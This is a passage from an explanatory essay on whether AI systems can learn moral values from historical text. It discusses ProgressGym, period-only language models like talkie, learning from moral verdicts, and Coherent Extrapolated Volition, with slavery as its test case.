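With DPO, the algorithm that only kept up with each century's values also predicted later centuries' values best. Extrapolation helped with RLHF. However, RLHF sometimes left the AI unable to follow instructions, and those rounds scored zero. Second-order extrapolation narrowly scored highest on co-evolving. Qiu and colleagues ran these tests only on the 8-billion-parameter models and call the results "far from conclusive".

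A more basic problem is that the simulated people may not differ enough. The models for all nine centuries gave similar answers to some groups of moral questions, so an AI could score well on those questions without tracking any change. Qiu and colleagues suggest that some basic moral views may really have been stable, but they concede that the models reflect historical trends only to a limited extent.

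The models' answers may also draw too much on knowledge from later periods. Llama 3 was trained on modern text before any of the historical material, and another modern model cleaned that material and translated it into modern English. When asked about God and the king, the 13th-century model answered that "in many monarchies, the King is often considered to be appointed by God", which sounds more like an encyclopedia than a medieval subject. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens, 2025) found that further training on old prose could fool an automated judge but not human readers. It tentatively concluded that a model may need to be trained on period text from the start.

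### Models that have read only old text

Several teams have since built such models. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes one with 13 billion parameters, trained on 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of English text from before 1931. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes another with 7.24 billion parameters, trained on text from 1700 to 1913, about 98 percent of it from Harvard's library.

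Yakura and colleagues compared talkie with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on twelve moral questions, and they gave opposite answers on ten. One of talkie's answers was that spanking a child is justifiable "because it prevents him from doing worse". Another was that marriages between people of different races would fail because "differences of race are hostile to harmony in marriage".

The figure of ten out of twelve probably exaggerates the general difference, since the researchers chose contested subjects. They also made GPT-5.5 pick a side after it had declined to in 94 of 300 trial answers. As a rough check, they compared talkie's answers with Gallup polls from the following decades, and the answers matched the majority view on five of eight questions.

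Talkie is limited evidence about slavery, because none of the twelve questions concerned it and the model's texts run to more than sixty years after abolition in the United States. It is better evidence that a model absorbs whatever prejudices its sources treat as normal. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) reports a similar result for Polish text from before 1918. Given the opening "The Jewish question in Galicia", the smaller of two models continued with a stock villain of the period, a Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness. The larger model imitated a demographic report and invented contradictory population figures. After a neutral opening about news from Warsaw, it wrote a birth notice that mentioned no ethnic group. These are single samples, and the first prompt invited hostility, so they show what the models can produce but not how often.

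Later values can still leak into such models. Luo and colleagues found knowledge of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 in their 1913 model, because their date filter had let in later volumes of a series that began before 1913. They warn that leaked values are harder to detect than leaked facts. Levine and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude to judge talkie's answers during training, and acknowledge that this inevitably gave talkie some modern habits.

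A strict cutoff also excludes later testimony about earlier events. In the late 1930s, the Federal Writers' Project, a US government program, collected more than 2,300 accounts of slavery from people who had lived through it. A model trained only on text up to 1930 should have none of these accounts in its training data.

Even a model without leaks would reflect what people published, which may differ from what they thought. *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well models represent the past, cautions that a model of texts may not be a model of their writers' minds.

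### Learning from verdicts as well as acts

The historical record includes both what people did and what they said was right, and the two often conflict. Thomas Jefferson enslaved more than 600 people over his lifetime and condemned slavery in his writings. His behavior alone would suggest that he valued owning people, and his writings alone that he thought it wrong.

To learn from verdicts, a program takes descriptions of acts that people have labeled acceptable or wrong. It then adjusts a score for each act so that the formula

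P(people call the act wrong) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−score))

fits the labels. This is the same curve as in the Bradley-Terry formula, but the program no longer has to work out why anyone acted as they did. If people condemn theft, a description of a theft teaches the program that theft is wrong, however common it is.

Stories can supply such labels. In 2020, Md Sultan Al Nahian and colleagues trained a program on *Goofus and Gallant*, an American children's comic in which Gallant behaves well and Goofus badly. For the ETHICS dataset, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues collected more than 130,000 examples, many of them everyday situations that paid workers had judged. They dropped examples if the workers disagreed too much.

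Today's language models learn from records of what people did and from people's moral judgments of it. A model learns to predict the next word of a plantation's account book in the same way as the next word of an abolitionist pamphlet. Developers then use ratings or written principles to favor some of what the model has learned, which gives present-day moral judgments the most influence over how it answers.

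Asking people for verdicts would not have solved the problem in 1820. Suppose 100 white residents of Charleston had judged the sentence "I returned a runaway to her owner", and 95 had called it acceptable. The score would be ln(5 ÷ 95), or about −2.9, which means strongly acceptable. Dropping disputed examples would have made matters worse, because it would have kept this example, on which nearly everyone agreed, and removed any on which abolitionists had begun to change minds.

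Legal verdicts had the same defect. In 1857 the US Supreme Court ruled that Black Americans could not be citizens, and southern courts generally did not let them testify against white people. So using verdicts still requires a normative assumption about whose judgment to trust. Their main advantage over conduct is that people often give reasons for them, which others can check.

### Extrapolating people's wishes

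A machine could also try to work out what people would conclude if they examined their reasons properly. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI theorist Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that a superintelligent machine should do what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster" and were closer to the people we wish we were. The machine should also account for how people would influence one another as they grew. He wanted it to discover which ordinary practices people would later see as crimes, as they came to see slavery.

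In his simplest example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Knowing more would change his request. In a harder case, Fred wants to kill Steve and says that Steve is dangerous. In fact he hates Steve, but he believes that hatred never justifies killing and wants to become less hateful. The machine would extrapolate how Fred would think if he became less hateful, find that he would be horrified by the plan, and not count the killing among his wishes.

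Yudkowsky names three things that make an extrapolation less reliable. "Spread" means the person's future wishes are unpredictable, and "muddle" means they contradict one another. "Distance" measures how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as he is now. When combining many people's wishes, the machine would consider how strong and clear each wish is as well as how many people hold it, so a strong, clear wish held by 10 percent of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60 percent.

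In 1820 this would have had a clear advantage over learning from archives, because the machine would have considered the wishes of everyone alive, including enslaved people. Their opposition would probably have kept slavery from counting as a shared human wish. But the machine might have left slavery in place if the owners' extrapolated wishes still favored it, because Yudkowsky's rules require less agreement to prevent something than to bring about a specific change, and ending slavery would have been a change. Yudkowsky came to think that such rules could create too much inertia, and within two days of writing the essay he had made them an optional part of the plan.

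Much would depend on the ideals a person started with. Fred wishes he were less hateful, but a slave owner who wished he were stricter might become worse as the machine extrapolated his values. LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* lists two main problems with the proposal, that human values may not converge and that such a machine would be very difficult to build. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* recommends the idea only for a very advanced AI whose designers are extremely confident that they can give it complicated goals.

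### Why a trend is not automatically progress

Values change in many directions, and the data do not show which changes are improvements. In 1500 England had no part in the Atlantic slave trade, but by the mid-18th century Britain led it. A machine that projected this trend in 1750 would have predicted more slavery. ProgressGym's scoring would have counted an AI's move toward the values of 1750 as progress.

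Qiu and colleagues call their approach "strictly value-neutral" because it assumes no particular direction of progress. But their scoring rests on the normative assumption that later values are better, which not everyone shares. In Yakura and colleagues' experiment, 54 to 61 percent of each group thought, before using either model, that people today value kindness and honesty less than people did a century ago. In the group that used talkie, the figure fell from 61 to 41 percent after a session of about 20 minutes.

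One reply is that slavery conflicted with principles its defenders already accepted, so a machine could criticize it without needing a new standard. In 1790 Benjamin Franklin published a satire in which an Algerian official defends the enslavement of Christians with the same arguments that a Georgia congressman had just used to defend American slavery. A reader who rejected the first defense had a reason to reject the second. People who talked to talkie similarly criticized it for endorsing equality in general but not for particular groups.

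A person whose principles conflict can become consistent by giving up the better one. In the 1850s, for example, the Virginia writer George Fitzhugh argued that slavery would benefit white workers too. Anyone who thinks Fitzhugh resolved the conflict in the wrong direction needs a reason beyond consistency.

Many defenders of slavery relied on false claims, for example that enslaved people were content or could not look after themselves. A machine with better information could discount judgments that depended on those claims. This works less well for an owner who understood the harm he was doing and cared more about the income.

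The testimony of those harmed is the most direct evidence of what slavery did to people. Douglass described from experience the whippings, the hunger and the separation of families, and his account fills part of the gap left by owners' records. Even so, someone has to decide whose losses matter. When the British Parliament abolished slavery in most of the empire in 1833, it granted owners £20 million in compensation and gave nothing to the people they had enslaved. A machine that gave equal weight to every claim of loss would include the owners' claims.

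A designer who gives priority to people held by force therefore brings in a moral standard. That standard is easier to defend than the assumption that later values are better, because it would have counted against slavery in 1750, when it was expanding.
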